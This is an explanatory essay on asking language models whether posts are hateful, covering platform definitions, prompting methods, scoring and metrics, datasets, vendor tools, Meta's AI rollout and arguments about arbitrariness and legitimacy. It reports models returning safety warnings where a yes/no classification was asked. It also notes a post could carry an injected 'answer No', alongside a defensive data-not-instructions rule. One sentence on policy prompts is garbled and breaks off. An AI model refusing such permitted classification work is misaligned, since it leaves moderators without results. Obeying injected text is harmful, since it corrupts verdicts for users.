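# Asking Language Models Whether a Post Is Hateful: Accuracy, Consistency and Justification in Prompted Content Moderation

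## How a language model is asked whether a post is hateful

Content moderation is the work online platforms do to find posts that break the law or their own rules, and to act on them. The EU's Digital Services Act, in the text the Council of the European Union issued in 2022, defines it to include both automated and human work. The actions it lists include deleting a post, showing it to fewer people, stopping it from earning money, blocking access to it, and suspending the account behind it.

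Hate speech is one of the things platforms look for. For years they automated part of the search with classifiers, programs that engineers train on thousands of posts that people have already labelled. A large language model instead learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and developers then train it further to follow written instructions. A moderator can therefore give it a post and ask whether the post is hateful.

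### No single definition

The meaning of "hateful" depends on who is asking. International human rights law has no universal definition of hate speech, according to the United Nations' online explainer *Understanding hate speech*. The UN's own working definition covers a broad range of conduct but limits the targets to people, and it excludes attacks on states, public officials or the tenets of a faith.

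*A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) collects 20 definitions from research papers, platforms, official documents and two chatbots, and breaks them into 14 building blocks. It treats four as core: a form of communication, a target, hostile content, and a link between the hostility and a trait that the target's group shares or supposedly shares. Without that link, the language is offensive but isn't hate speech. For example, calling a named politician the dumbest in the country isn't hate speech, because the insult doesn't involve a group trait.

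Beyond that core, the definitions differ among Meta's *Hateful conduct* policy for Facebook, Instagram and Threads; YouTube's *Hate speech policy*; and the Council of the European Union's *Council Framework Decision 2008/913/JHA* (2008), which requires EU member states to criminalize certain speech.

| | Who can be the target | What conduct counts | Quoting and counterspeech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | People, by race, ethnicity, caste, national origin, religion, disability, serious disease, sex, gender identity or sexual orientation; age only in combination with another trait; migrants and refugees only against the worst attacks | Dehumanising comparisons, slurs, harmful stereotypes, allegations of serious crime or immorality, serious insults, calls for exclusion | Allowed where the speaker's intention is clear; satire allowed in some cases |
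| YouTube | People, by most of the same traits, plus age, immigration status, veteran status, and being a victim of a major violent event or a victim's relative | Encouraging violence, inciting hatred, dehumanising, claims of inferiority, supremacism, denial of well-documented violent events | May be allowed with educational, documentary, scientific or artistic context |
| Council of the European Union | Groups or their members, by race, colour, religion, descent, or national or ethnic origin | Intentional public incitement to violence or hatred; condoning or denying genocide and similar crimes in a way likely to incite either | No separate exemption; only intentional conduct counts, and free-expression guarantees still apply |

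An insult aimed at women as a group can break both Meta's and YouTube's rules and still fall outside what the EU requires its members to criminalize. YouTube's rules protect veterans, while Meta's do not list them. The exemptions also require different evidence. For a video, YouTube requires the excusing context to appear in the images or audio and does not accept it in the title or description, so a model that receives only a title cannot apply that rule.

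Platforms also change their rules. Naidu (2025) reported in *YouTube details out criteria for educational, artistic, and public interest exceptions* that YouTube expanded its exceptions in December 2025. Meta used to ban comparing women to household objects, according to its change log, but its current list does not include that ban.

### Three ways to ask

"Norlanders are too lazy to mow their own lawns" is a mild post about an invented nationality. The shortest way to ask a model whether it is hateful is with a question alone.

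> Is the following text hateful or not? Answer only Yes or No.
> Text: "Norlanders are too lazy to mow their own lawns."

Kumarage, Bhattacharjee and Garland (2024) used almost this wording to prompt GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Falcon in autumn 2023 for *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Combat Online Hate*. The prompt doesn't define "hateful", so the model has to rely on whatever meaning it learned in training.

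A platform that wants its own rules applied can put them in the prompt. Researchers call this policy-as-prompt.

> Our rules forbid insults to people's character based on their nationality. They allow posts that repeat such an insult in order to condemn it. Does the following text break the rules? Answer only Yes or No.
> Text: "Norlanders are too lazy to mow their own lawns."

Real policy prompts run longer. *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough*, a paper on *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (2026)

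One prompt has a separate section of rules for each of three verdicts: hate speech, offensive and normal. Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026), in *To Jev or Not?*, add an instruction to treat the post as data and not as instructions. This is a sensible precaution because a post can contain a line such as "answer No".

The last way is to show the model some decided cases.

> Is the following text hateful or not? Answer only Yes or No.
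> Labelled Yes: "Keep Norlanders out of our schools."
> Labelled No: "My uncle calls Norlanders lazy. He has never met one."
> Text to judge: "Norlanders are too lazy to mow their own lawns."

This is few-shot prompting, while the other two prompts are zero-shot because neither contains a labelled example. The distinction is less clear in practice because YouTube's policy includes examples of banned sentences, so anyone who pastes the whole page into a prompt also supplies examples. Melis and colleagues kept examples out of their test definitions for this reason.

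Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, automate the choice of the prompt's examples by retrieving, for each new post, the five most similar past cases and their rulings. A moderator can also split the question into parts. Paschalides and colleagues ask separately whether a text targets people because of a group trait and whether it is abusive, and for three of their four datasets a fixed rule returns "hate" only if both answers are yes.

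### Fine-tuned classifiers and guard models

A fine-tuned classifier labels posts without being asked a question. Engineers build one by taking a pre-trained language model, often a small one from the BERT family, adding an output layer, and adjusting the weights until the outputs match human labels. Paschalides and colleagues trained one such model, DistilBERT, on 15,346 posts from a single dataset. The definition of hate speech is implicit in the labels, so a platform that changes its rules may need new labels and another round of training.

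Guard models are language models trained to flag unsafe content, often against a fixed list of harms. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) covers four moderation systems of this general kind: OpenAI's omni-moderation, Meta's Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard. Many guard models screen both people's messages to chatbots and the chatbots' replies. *SalamahBench* (2026) describes the usual output as a label (safe, controversial or unsafe), sometimes with a category of harm. The hate categories vary as much as platform policies do. ShieldGemma's definition mentions racial slurs, while WildGuard has no definition for its hate category.

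Guard models and prompted models have become harder to tell apart. The guard model in *SingGuard* (2026) has a default policy that the operator can replace at run time, and *CourtGuard* (2026) gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard a written policy and got back reasoning and a final verdict. Structured decision models, such as Jev, also take a question in ordinary language, and they return one of a fixed set of answers with a score. Now that guard models can read a policy too, the difference is that general-purpose models were not trained specifically for moderation.

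Large platforms rarely send every post to a large model. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical arrangement in which small, fast models handle most posts and a large model handles ambiguous cases such as sarcasm.

### From token probabilities to a decision

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the prompt, it computes a raw score $z_i$ for every token that could come next, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

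$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The operator sets the temperature, $T$. Suppose that for the Norlander post at $T = 1$, the model assigns "Yes" a probability of 0.60, "No" 0.36, and all other tokens combined 0.04. The software normally draws the next token at random according to these probabilities, so a hundred runs would produce about 60 answers of Yes, 36 of No, and a few that are neither.

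Lowering the temperature widens the gap between Yes and No. At $T = 0.5$ the odds of Yes against No are about 2.8 to 1, up from about 1.7 to 1. At $T = 0$ the software always picks the most probable token, so in principle every run returns Yes, and the answers don't show that the two probabilities were close. Melis and colleagues used 0.7 for Mistral and 0.95 for Llama 3 and Flan-T5, so each label still depended partly on chance.

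Next, software has to turn the reply into a label. In the tests by Kumarage and colleagues, models sometimes added explanations despite the instruction, and the researchers sorted those replies by keywords. Sometimes a model's safety training produced a warning about hateful or offensive language instead of an answer. The researchers counted these warnings as hate, which is defensible but means that a post can be labelled hateful because the model was overcautious. Newer set-ups restrict replies more tightly. Paschalides and colleagues made the commercial models return a fixed data format with no explanation.

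An operator who wants a score can skip the random draw and read the probabilities directly. For the Norlander post, keeping only the two permitted answers gives 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.36), or 0.625. The operator can also ask the model for a score. *Prefix Probing* (2025) includes a prompt, written for chatbot messages, for both a label and a risk score between 0 and 1. The model generates that score as text, so it may not match the token probability. Neither kind of score is automatically calibrated, meaning that posts scored 0.625 may not be hateful 62.5% of the time. If the model writes reasoning before its verdict, the probability of "Yes" also depends on the reasoning it happened to produce.

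People then choose the threshold. A platform might remove posts that score 0.90 or more, send those between 0.50 and 0.90 to a human, and leave the rest up. It would send the Norlander post to a human, while a platform that removes posts at 0.60 would remove the same post with the same score.

*BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) describes a chatbot safety system that uses a small trained classifier. The system refuses a message when the probability of "unsafe" is at least 0.43. Otherwise, it sends the message to review if the most probable label has a probability of 0.55 or less, and allows it if not. An alternative setting lowers the refusal threshold to 0.35, which catches more unsafe messages but also causes more false alarms.

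A platform also chooses what to do about a post that breaks its rules. YouTube, for example, removes the video and emails the uploader. A first violation usually brings only a warning, but YouTube can terminate a channel that gets three strikes within 90 days.

### Measuring accuracy and agreement

Suppose a model judges 1,000 posts that people have already labelled.

| | People: hateful | People: not hateful | Total |
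|---|---|---|---|
| Model: hateful | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Model: not hateful | 20 | 860 | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged posts that really are hateful: 80 of 120, or 0.67. Recall is the share of hateful posts that the model flags: 80 of 100, or 0.80. Raising the threshold usually improves precision and costs recall. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} \approx 0.73$$

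Accuracy, the share of all posts judged correctly, is 0.94 here, but a model that never flags anything would score 0.90. Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, shows a much larger difference. The non-hateful class has an F1 of 0.97, so macro-F1 is 0.85, compared with 0.47 for the model that never flags anything.

Precision also depends heavily on how common hate is. On a feed where one post in a hundred is hateful, the same model catches 8 of the 10 hateful posts in every 1,000 and wrongly flags about 44 of the other 990, so precision falls to roughly 15%. Hate is far more common in test sets, at between 24% and 69% in the four that Paschalides and colleagues used.

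Cohen's kappa measures how far two judges agree beyond what chance would give. The judges can be a model and a person, two models, or one model on two occasions. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement expected by chance,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

In the table, the judges agree on 94% of posts. The model flags 12% and the people 10%, so by chance they would both say "hateful" on 1.2% of posts and both say "not hateful" on 79.2%. Expected agreement, $p_e$, is therefore 0.804, and kappa is 0.69. Kappa can look low when one label is rare, because expected agreement is then high. Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula but estimates chance agreement as $2\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the average share of posts the two judges flag. AC1 here is 0.93. A reader who sees only one of these figures can badly misjudge how often the judges differ.

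### The datasets

Six English-language datasets recur in the research.

- HateCheck is a set of short constructed cases, organised into 29 tests of specific abilities and covering seven target groups. Some cases are traps for keyword matching, such as "They are building a new dyke near the beach."
- HateXplain has posts from Twitter and Gab, a lightly moderated social network, with the labels hate speech, offensive or normal.
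- Measuring Hate Speech has comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter, with judgments from several annotators.
- Dynamically Generated Hate, which some papers call Dynamic or Learning from the Worst, has texts that people wrote over four rounds to fool a classifier, including near-copies with a small change that reverses the label.
- Latent Hatred has tweets from US extremist groups and their followers, with labels for hate that the author implies without stating it.
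- ToxiGen has about 274,000 toxic and harmless statements about demographic groups, which researchers generated with GPT-3. Most of the toxic ones are implicit.

These datasets also define hate speech differently. Dynamically Generated Hate excludes attacks on people solely for being men, white or heterosexual, whereas Measuring Hate Speech covers hostility based on any innate characteristic. HateXplain's annotation instructions are unpublished, so Paschalides and colleagues borrowed a definition from an earlier dataset whose three labels HateXplain had adopted.

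## The case for moderating by prompt

*AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale* (Willner, 2026) reports that when a platform changed its rules, relabelling the posts used to train its classifier took weeks or even months. A platform that keeps its rules in a prompt can edit them and apply the new version to the next post. Supporters of prompting add that it needs little labelled data, is more consistent than thousands of human reviewers, spares people from reading abuse, and can weigh context.

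Most of these supporters build or sell the systems. Dave Willner, for example, led trust and safety at OpenAI and then co-founded Zentropi, which develops a classifier that follows written rules. They know the work well, but their jobs also mean that most of the performance figures come from companies with a stake in the result.

### Changing the rules by editing text

OpenAI described the method in *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (August 2023). Policy experts write a rule, pick a small number of posts and label them. GPT-4 labels the same posts using the rule, without being given the experts' labels. Where the labels differ, the experts ask the model for its reasoning, look for an ambiguity in the rule and rewrite it. They repeat this until they are satisfied. To handle large volumes, they can then train a much smaller model on GPT-4's labels.

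Suppose the rule forbids "insults based on nationality", and an expert has labelled "Norlander coffee is undrinkable" as allowed. GPT-4 labels it a violation because "insults" could cover a country's coffee as well as its people. The expert changes the wording to "insults to people's character" and runs the test again. OpenAI said this loop cuts policy development from months to hours.

OpenAI found GPT-4 less effective than experienced moderators but better than lightly trained ones, according to Semafor's *Can ChatGPT become a content moderator*. OpenAI also warned that the model could have picked up biases in training, and wanted people to keep checking its output.

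Palla, Redondo García and colleagues at Spotify later named the method in *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025), which compares it with the usual pipeline of annotating posts and training a model on them. In that pipeline, annotators disagree, and relabelling old posts when the guidelines change is often impractical. Policy-as-prompt puts the guidelines directly in the model's prompt.

Palla and colleagues also describe a drawback of this shortcut. One annotator's misreading makes little difference in a large dataset, but errors in a prompt are not diluted in this way, because its wording has to convey the whole policy. Even changing paragraphs to bullet points can change the results.

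Writing policies for a model is therefore a distinct skill. Willner and Chakrabarti (2024), in *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification*, warn that if a hate speech policy doesn't define the protected groups, a model may leave out gender or include hobbyists. They advise writers to define every key term, put permitted speech near the top, and list what each category excludes as well as what it includes. They admit that the resulting documents can be hard to maintain and hard for people to read. A platform could easily end up with separate rules for its users and its model.

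Prompting removes the need to label thousands of posts for training, but people still have to label test posts, because comparing the model's decisions with human ones is the main way to find out whether it applies the policy as intended. Writing a new rule is now very quick, but checking it can take much longer. In January 2026 Willner used Zentropi's software to produce a classifier for requests to undress or sexualise real people in images. The work took about an hour, and the classifier performed well on the examples he had collected. He had not tried it on a second dataset, where he expected somewhat lower accuracy.

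### One model in place of many reviewers

Human reviewers can read the same rule differently, and some take longer than others to adjust when it changes. OpenAI argued that a language model labels more consistently because it adapts to new wording at once. Willner and Chakrabarti similarly argue that large labelling teams are complicated to set up and slow to redirect. The argument is strongest when a rule changes, because the model then judges every later post against the same wording. The same post may still get different verdicts, since chance and small differences in the prompt can both affect the model's answer.

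Centralising decisions also spreads mistakes further, because a badly worded prompt affects every post the model checks, while a reviewer who misreads a rule gets only her own queue wrong. Meta disclosed in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that a bug more than doubled its false positives for a very brief period in late 2025. Meta did not say what kind of system had the bug, but the episode illustrates how quickly a fault can spread when software makes the decisions.

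The argument about moderators' health depends less on accuracy. Constant exposure to abuse can cause exhaustion and psychological stress, and a model good enough to take over part of the queue reduces that exposure even if it doesn't outperform people. *CoPE* (2025), the paper on Zentropi's model, predicts that the newer tools will need less labelling by people and expose reviewers to less graphic material. Willner used an experimental AI agent to find example prompts for his classifier because he didn't want to read them himself. Some exposure remains, because people still label the test posts and handle the hardest cases.

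Supporters expect the largest gain over older tools to come from using context. A keyword filter can't distinguish "Norlanders are lazy" from "A man on the bus told my son that Norlanders are lazy." A model can, and a written policy can specify how to treat each post. Willner and Chakrabarti's sample policy has a separate category for text that contains hateful language but describes a situation that is not itself hateful. A platform could leave such posts up or send them to a human reviewer.

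However, the model can use only the context it receives, and it may handle even that badly. Boicel (2024), in *Using LLMs to Moderate Content*, reported informal tests of GPT-4 that began in September 2023. When she typed in a quotation from a Malcolm X speech that contained a racial slur, GPT-4 returned a content warning and no information about the speaker or the history. It returned an explanation when she uploaded a screenshot of the same quotation. She mostly tested the chatbot's own reactions, without a platform's policy in the prompt, so her results are weak evidence about policy-as-prompt and weaker evidence about current models. They still show why a platform can't assume that a model will recognise a quotation.

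Supporters also value models' explanations. Human moderators often can't give a concrete reason for a decision, according to Tech Policy Press' *Dave Willner on Moderating with AI*, while a model can write one every time. However, the reason a model writes may not describe what actually produced the decision.

### Models built to take a written policy

In January 2024, even supporters of moderating by prompt thought general-purpose models were not ready for production. Willner and Chakrabarti wrote that these models cost too much per decision and were too slow to moderate in real time. They hoped for a new generation of models specialised in interpreting content policies.

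They went on to build one, a small model called CoPE with 9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Willner says that it matches the accuracy of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and answers in under 200 milliseconds on a single consumer graphics card. He also says that larger models tend to classify posts in line with their own safety training, and that his team trained CoPE to follow the policy text. He accepts that highly subjective categories may still be unsuitable, and that performance across languages is hard to confirm. He says the method works where people can already reasonably agree on what a policy means. It is often unclear whether they can do so for hate speech.

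OpenAI released its own version, gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that it comes in two sizes, which anyone can download, modify and run. OpenAI had already built a similar internal tool, Safety Reasoner, by rewarding a model when its judgments matched those of human experts. Human labels therefore helped create the general ability to apply a policy, even though a new policy doesn't require a new training set.

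The test results come from OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). OpenAI gave the model several policies at once and counted its answer for a text as correct only if it labelled the text correctly under all of them.

| Model | Texts labelled correctly under every policy |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
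| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the special training | 32.5% |

These percentages understate how often the models were right on any single policy. With five policies and independent errors, for example, a model that was right about 86% of the time on each would be right on all five about 46% of the time. It is more useful to compare the last row with the second, which shows that the special training raised the same underlying model's score by almost 14 points. The trained model's lead over gpt-5-thinking is small, and gpt-5-thinking scored higher on ToxicChat, a public set of messages to a chatbot. OpenAI did not give separate scores for hate speech.

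OpenAI also admitted that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, and that the model is too demanding to run easily on everything a platform carries. For some subjects, OpenAI itself uses small classifiers to pick out the relevant content, then runs Safety Reasoner on it. In some of its 2025 launches, safety reasoning used up to 16% of total computing power.

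These limits narrow the case for prompting. A platform with stable rules and a large archive of good labels may be better off training a classifier. Prompting has the advantage when a harm is new, when the rules keep changing, or when a small forum has its own rules and few examples. OpenAI has since begun to supply rules as well. Its *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) released ready-made policies written as prompts. These save developers work, but many services could end up enforcing rules that one company wrote.

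### Perspective closes and Meta expands

Perspective API, the best-known tool of the older kind, will stay in service only until 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw, a Google unit, built it with Google's Counter Abuse Technology team, and publishers and platforms use it to score comments for qualities such as toxicity. Customers will get no direct help in moving to a replacement. Jigsaw says it is closing the tool because AI has advanced and demand for a standalone tool has fallen, which doesn't establish that prompted models are more accurate. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) raise the concern that researchers will also lose a shared measuring instrument.

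Some critics of automated moderation no longer expect it to go away. In 2020 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called for platforms' automated moderation during the pandemic to be temporary. In July 2026 it published *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026). Firm evidence of who uses prompted models, and for what, is harder to find. OpenAI uses Safety Reasoner in its own products. It also named Discord as an early tester of gpt-oss-safeguard, but that does not mean Discord has deployed it.

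Meta has disclosed much more. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would deploy "more advanced AI systems" across its apps over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. These systems are built on large language models, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta said they work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas its earlier coverage was around 80 languages. Meta promised in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) to switch to AI-first enforcement only after a system had consistently outperformed the existing ones in all its tests. People would still write the policies and make the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts.

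The early results that Meta published in March covered content other than hate speech. The systems found more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes, and they stopped 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details. Those results don't carry over easily to hate speech, because whether a shop is fake doesn't depend on the reviewer's politics, but reasonable people disagree about whether a joke about a nationality is hateful.

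In June the Financial Times reported that language models had already taken over half of Meta's human review requests, and that the share would reach nine in ten for some types of content by the end of 2026. heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, which summarises the report, adds that Meta trained the models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals. Meta's experience is weaker evidence about prompting than about language models in moderation generally, because prompting is supposed to make such decisions unnecessary.

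### What Meta's figures leave open

Meta says that in tests since March, its newer systems have on average made 13% fewer mistakes than humans when enforcing its rules and found 10% more violations, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. If both figures hold for the same posts, the improvement is real and not just the effect of a lower threshold for flagging posts.

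Meta gave only averages, not broken down by type of content or language. It also didn't give the human error rate, so we can't tell how many mistakes remain after a 13% reduction. Meta's regular reports give a rough idea of error rates, but they cover its whole operation and a period before the rollout. The company says it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything posted. Errors are a much larger share of removals. The news aggregator Particle.news, in *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes*, put precision in the third quarter of 2025 above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. At 87%, about one removal in eight would be a mistake.

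Meta also did not say who decided what counted as a mistake. In March it said it compares a system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. If those reviewers also set the standard for the 13% figure, a "mistake" is a decision that Meta's own reviewers disagreed with. Meta is starting to use AI to measure how much violating content remains on its platforms, which makes outside checks more important.

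The 10% figure also depends on where Meta looks. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* describes its decision in January 2025 to focus its own searches on illegal and severe violations and rely more on user reports for the rest. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that removals for hateful conduct fell to 3.4 million in the first quarter of 2025, from 7.4 million a year earlier. A 10% gain in finding violations is small compared with that drop, which came from a policy decision.

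*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarises a much more negative account that Meta employees gave the Guardian in November 2026. They said the AI systems often miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts that should stay up. Some teams had shrunk to two-thirds or half their former size, and one employee called the situation "really a mess". Meta rejected the criticism, repeated the 13% and 10% figures, and said people can appeal.

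We can't calculate an error rate from the employees' accounts, and people whose colleagues are losing their jobs have reasons to be critical. But the employees could be right even if Meta's average is accurate. Suppose that nine in ten decisions are in languages where the new systems make 20% fewer mistakes than human moderators, and the rest are in languages where they make 50% more. If human moderators err equally often in both groups, the systems' total is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.87 of the human total, or 13% fewer mistakes. Users in the second group would still face more mistakes and depend more on appeals, and the employees said it has become much harder to get a difficult case to someone who can help.

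## Two objections: arbitrary treatment and missing legitimacy

Even if Meta's averages are right and its newer systems make fewer mistakes than people, someone whose post is removed could still complain that an equally good system would have left it up, or that nobody at the company has to answer for the decision. Better accuracy doesn't fully answer either complaint.

### The argument from arbitrariness

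The first complaint can be set out in four steps.

1. A platform should treat like cases alike.
2. A prompted model's verdict on a post can depend on which model the platform picked, how someone worded the prompt, and the day the model ran.
3. Nobody can defend those choices over equally good alternatives that would have reversed the verdict.
4. The verdict is therefore arbitrary, and it wrongs the person who wrote the post.

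The main evidence for this argument is predictive multiplicity, where several models or prompts are about equally accurate overall but disagree on individual cases. Suppose two models each misjudge 60 of the same 1,000 posts. If they misjudge the same 60, it makes no difference which one the platform picks. If their mistakes don't overlap, they disagree about 120 posts, and the platform can't choose between them on accuracy. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, warn of a "crisis in justifiability", because a person with an adverse result can point to an equally accurate model that would have treated them better.

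Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, measured this in fine-tuned classifiers, not prompted models. They fine-tuned a version of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, 40 times on ToxiGen, changing only the random seed between runs. The seed sets the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training posts, so there is no policy reason to prefer one seed over another. They dropped five runs that made too many errors and compared the other 35 models on four datasets. They then repeated the test with another RoBERTa model and comments from Jigsaw, keeping 16 of 20 runs.

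| | Trained on ToxiGen (35 models) | Trained on Jigsaw comments (16 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Posts on which at least two models disagree | 34.2% | 23.9% |
| Pairs of models that disagree, averaged over all posts | 8.3% | 6.9% |

Gomez and colleagues call the top row "arbitrariness" and compare the models to judges who flip coins in a third of their cases. That comparison overstates the result. A post counts in the top row even if 34 models agree and one dissents, and the figure can only rise as researchers add models. The bottom row is closer to the risk a user faces when a platform swaps one model for another. Together, the two rows imply that about six in seven models typically agreed on a contested post. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) similarly argues that the overlap between good models' predictions is what matters when predicting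 reoffending, and that worst-case analysis can make the problem look far more severe than it is.

Gomez and colleagues answer that the randomness itself is wrong, whatever its size and even when the verdict is correct. They would not object to the same amount of disagreement if it came from clear, explainable differences in how the models decide. They also found that, among the models trained on Jigsaw comments, racist speech drew conflicting verdicts more than twice as often as misogynistic or misandrist speech, so some groups' protection depended more on the random seed.

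The classifiers were weak, though. The main reference model scored 83% on ToxiGen but only 58% on Dynamically Generated Hate, where random guessing would score 50%, and models with accuracy that close to chance can disagree on many posts. In medicine, *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found less multiplicity when larger model capacity also improved accuracy. Researchers therefore can't use the figures from Gomez and colleagues as the disagreement rate for current prompted models and have to measure that rate separately.

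With a prompted model, changing the wording can have the same effect as changing the seed. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) tested 16 models on eight sets of factual questions, varying details such as the order of the answer options. On one medical set, accuracy hardly changed, but models changed their answers to more than half of the questions. These were older models, such as Llama 2, and they got fewer than a third of the medical questions right, so much of this was probably guessing. Still, someone who checks only the overall accuracy of a new moderation prompt could miss many changes in individual decisions.

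There is also some evidence that a model's decision can depend on the day it is asked. In *Watch Your Language*, Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric (2023) asked language models to apply online communities' rules and saw performance change over time, but couldn't say why.

A writer's style can also affect decisions when the model and prompt stay fixed. Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, had models rewrite consumers' financial complaints in different styles, with instructions to keep every fact. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini and Jev then decided what each customer should get. Two versions of the same complaint received different decisions about money between 2.6% and 6.3% of the time. These rates aren't negligible, because awards of money were rare, at about 9% in one comparison. But changes to the relevant facts had 49 to 387 times as much effect as changes of style, so the systems responded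 mostly to the merits. Style may be harder to separate from the merits in hate speech, because tone is often part of what makes a post hateful.

### When arbitrariness is a wrong

Even if verdicts depend on indefensible choices, they may not wrong anyone. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the law professor Deborah Hellman deny that such decisions generally do. Using hiring and lending as examples, they ask what people mean when they call a decision arbitrary.

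If people who call a decision arbitrary mean that it was unpredictable, Creel and Hellman reply that an applicant has no general right to predict whom an employer will choose. If they mean that no rule governed it, the charge doesn't fit an algorithm, which is a rule. Most plausibly, they mean that the decision was unreasonable because it served the decision-maker's own goals badly. But a bank that turns away good borrowers mainly harms itself, and it has no duty to strangers to be good at making money.

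They give the same analysis of the demand to treat like cases alike. The demand may mean that a platform must apply one rule consistently, which a single fixed model at temperature 0 should in principle do for identical posts. Or it may mean that the rule must give the same result for cases that are alike in the ways that matter. Suppose a model removes "Norlanders are too lazy to mow their lawns" and keeps "Norlanders can't be bothered to mow their lawns". One of those verdicts is presumably a mistake, so on this reading the complaint is about accuracy.

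This reasoning is stronger for banks than for platforms. Creel and Hellman make exceptions where other rights are involved, as in criminal justice, and where people have relied on announced criteria. Platforms publish their rules, and people write with those rules in mind. A platform that removes a post for hate speech also accuses its author of hate speech, which looks more like a penalty than a refused loan does. The reliance exception may be narrow, since Creel and Hellman doubt that reliance usually binds an employer, but it fits moderation better than hiring.

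Gomez and colleagues appeal to human rights law instead. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights permits restrictions on expression only if the law provides for them and they are necessary for a legitimate aim, and a restriction that depends on a random seed meets neither condition. They accept that the treaty mainly binds states and doesn't directly impose duties on companies.

Creel and Hellman worry much more about scale. If one hiring manager has an irrational dislike of purple shoelaces, an applicant who wears them misses out on one job. If every employer uses software with the same quirk, the applicant can't find work anywhere. A harm that large needs a justification, and there is none if the rule is arbitrary. Buying from different companies may not help if they all trained their models on similar data, because the models may then make the same mistakes.

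In content moderation, the equivalent is a writer whose dialect a widely used model misclassifies as abuse. She could lose posts on every platform that uses the model, so switching between them wouldn't help. Losing a post usually matters less than losing a job, and Creel and Hellman say the moral concern is smaller when people lose something less important. But for someone who earns a living online, losing posts may matter almost as much as losing a job.

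Their remedy is to keep several models of similar accuracy and pick one at random for each decision, so that one model's errors don't shut the same person out every time. But this means that identical posts would, by design, get different verdicts, which violates the principle of treating like cases alike. A determined abuser could also keep resubmitting a post until it reached a model that allowed it. A platform with one fixed model avoids these problems, but its mistakes keep falling on the same people. Critics who call prompted moderation arbitrary need to decide whether they object more to inconsistent verdicts or to repeated mistakes against the same people, because fixing one makes the other worse.

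In her later work, Creel argues that people shut out by a system can reasonably reject it if a feasible, cheap alternative would reduce exclusion instead of moving it to someone else. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) objects that she puts too much weight on whether an applicant gets past the software, when what matters is whether the applicant gets the job. For a post, the corresponding question is whether an appeal restores it. A quick, competent appeal might protect a writer whose post was misread better than random selection would, and it wouldn't reward resubmission.

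### The argument from legitimacy

The other complaint would remain even if every verdict were stable and correct.

1. A platform that restricts speech exercises power over people and has to justify it to them.
2. A correct result is not enough. Somebody must answer for the decision, the reasons must be public, and the person affected must be able to contest it.
3. A prompted model can't provide these things on its own.
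4. Models should therefore only assist the people who decide.

Huang (2024), in *Content Moderation by LLM*, gives the fullest defence of the first two steps. He argues that platforms have to earn acceptance through the way they govern, because they have neither constitutions nor elections to give them legitimacy. He separates easy cases, where the answer is clear, from hard ones, where reasonable people disagree about it. In easy cases, users mainly need decisions to be accurate, quick and open to public scrutiny. In hard cases, an accuracy score means little, and legitimacy depends on good reasons and on the user's chance to take part.

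Hate speech produces many hard cases. Huang gives the example "William is such a Cheesehead", where an American may read "Cheesehead" as a fond name for a Green Bay Packers fan and a Dutch reader may read it as a wartime slur. Judges also disagree, though they have far more time than moderators. The US Supreme Court decided 43 free speech cases in the 20 years to June 2024, with dissents in 26.

Applying a rule correctly can also give the wrong result. Facebook removed a comment that called another user a "cowardly bot", and the Oversight Board, which reviews some of Meta's decisions, agreed that the removal followed Meta's rules. The Board still overturned the removal because it conflicted with Meta's values and with human rights law. A model given only the rules in its prompt could have applied them correctly and reached the same result that the Board rejected.

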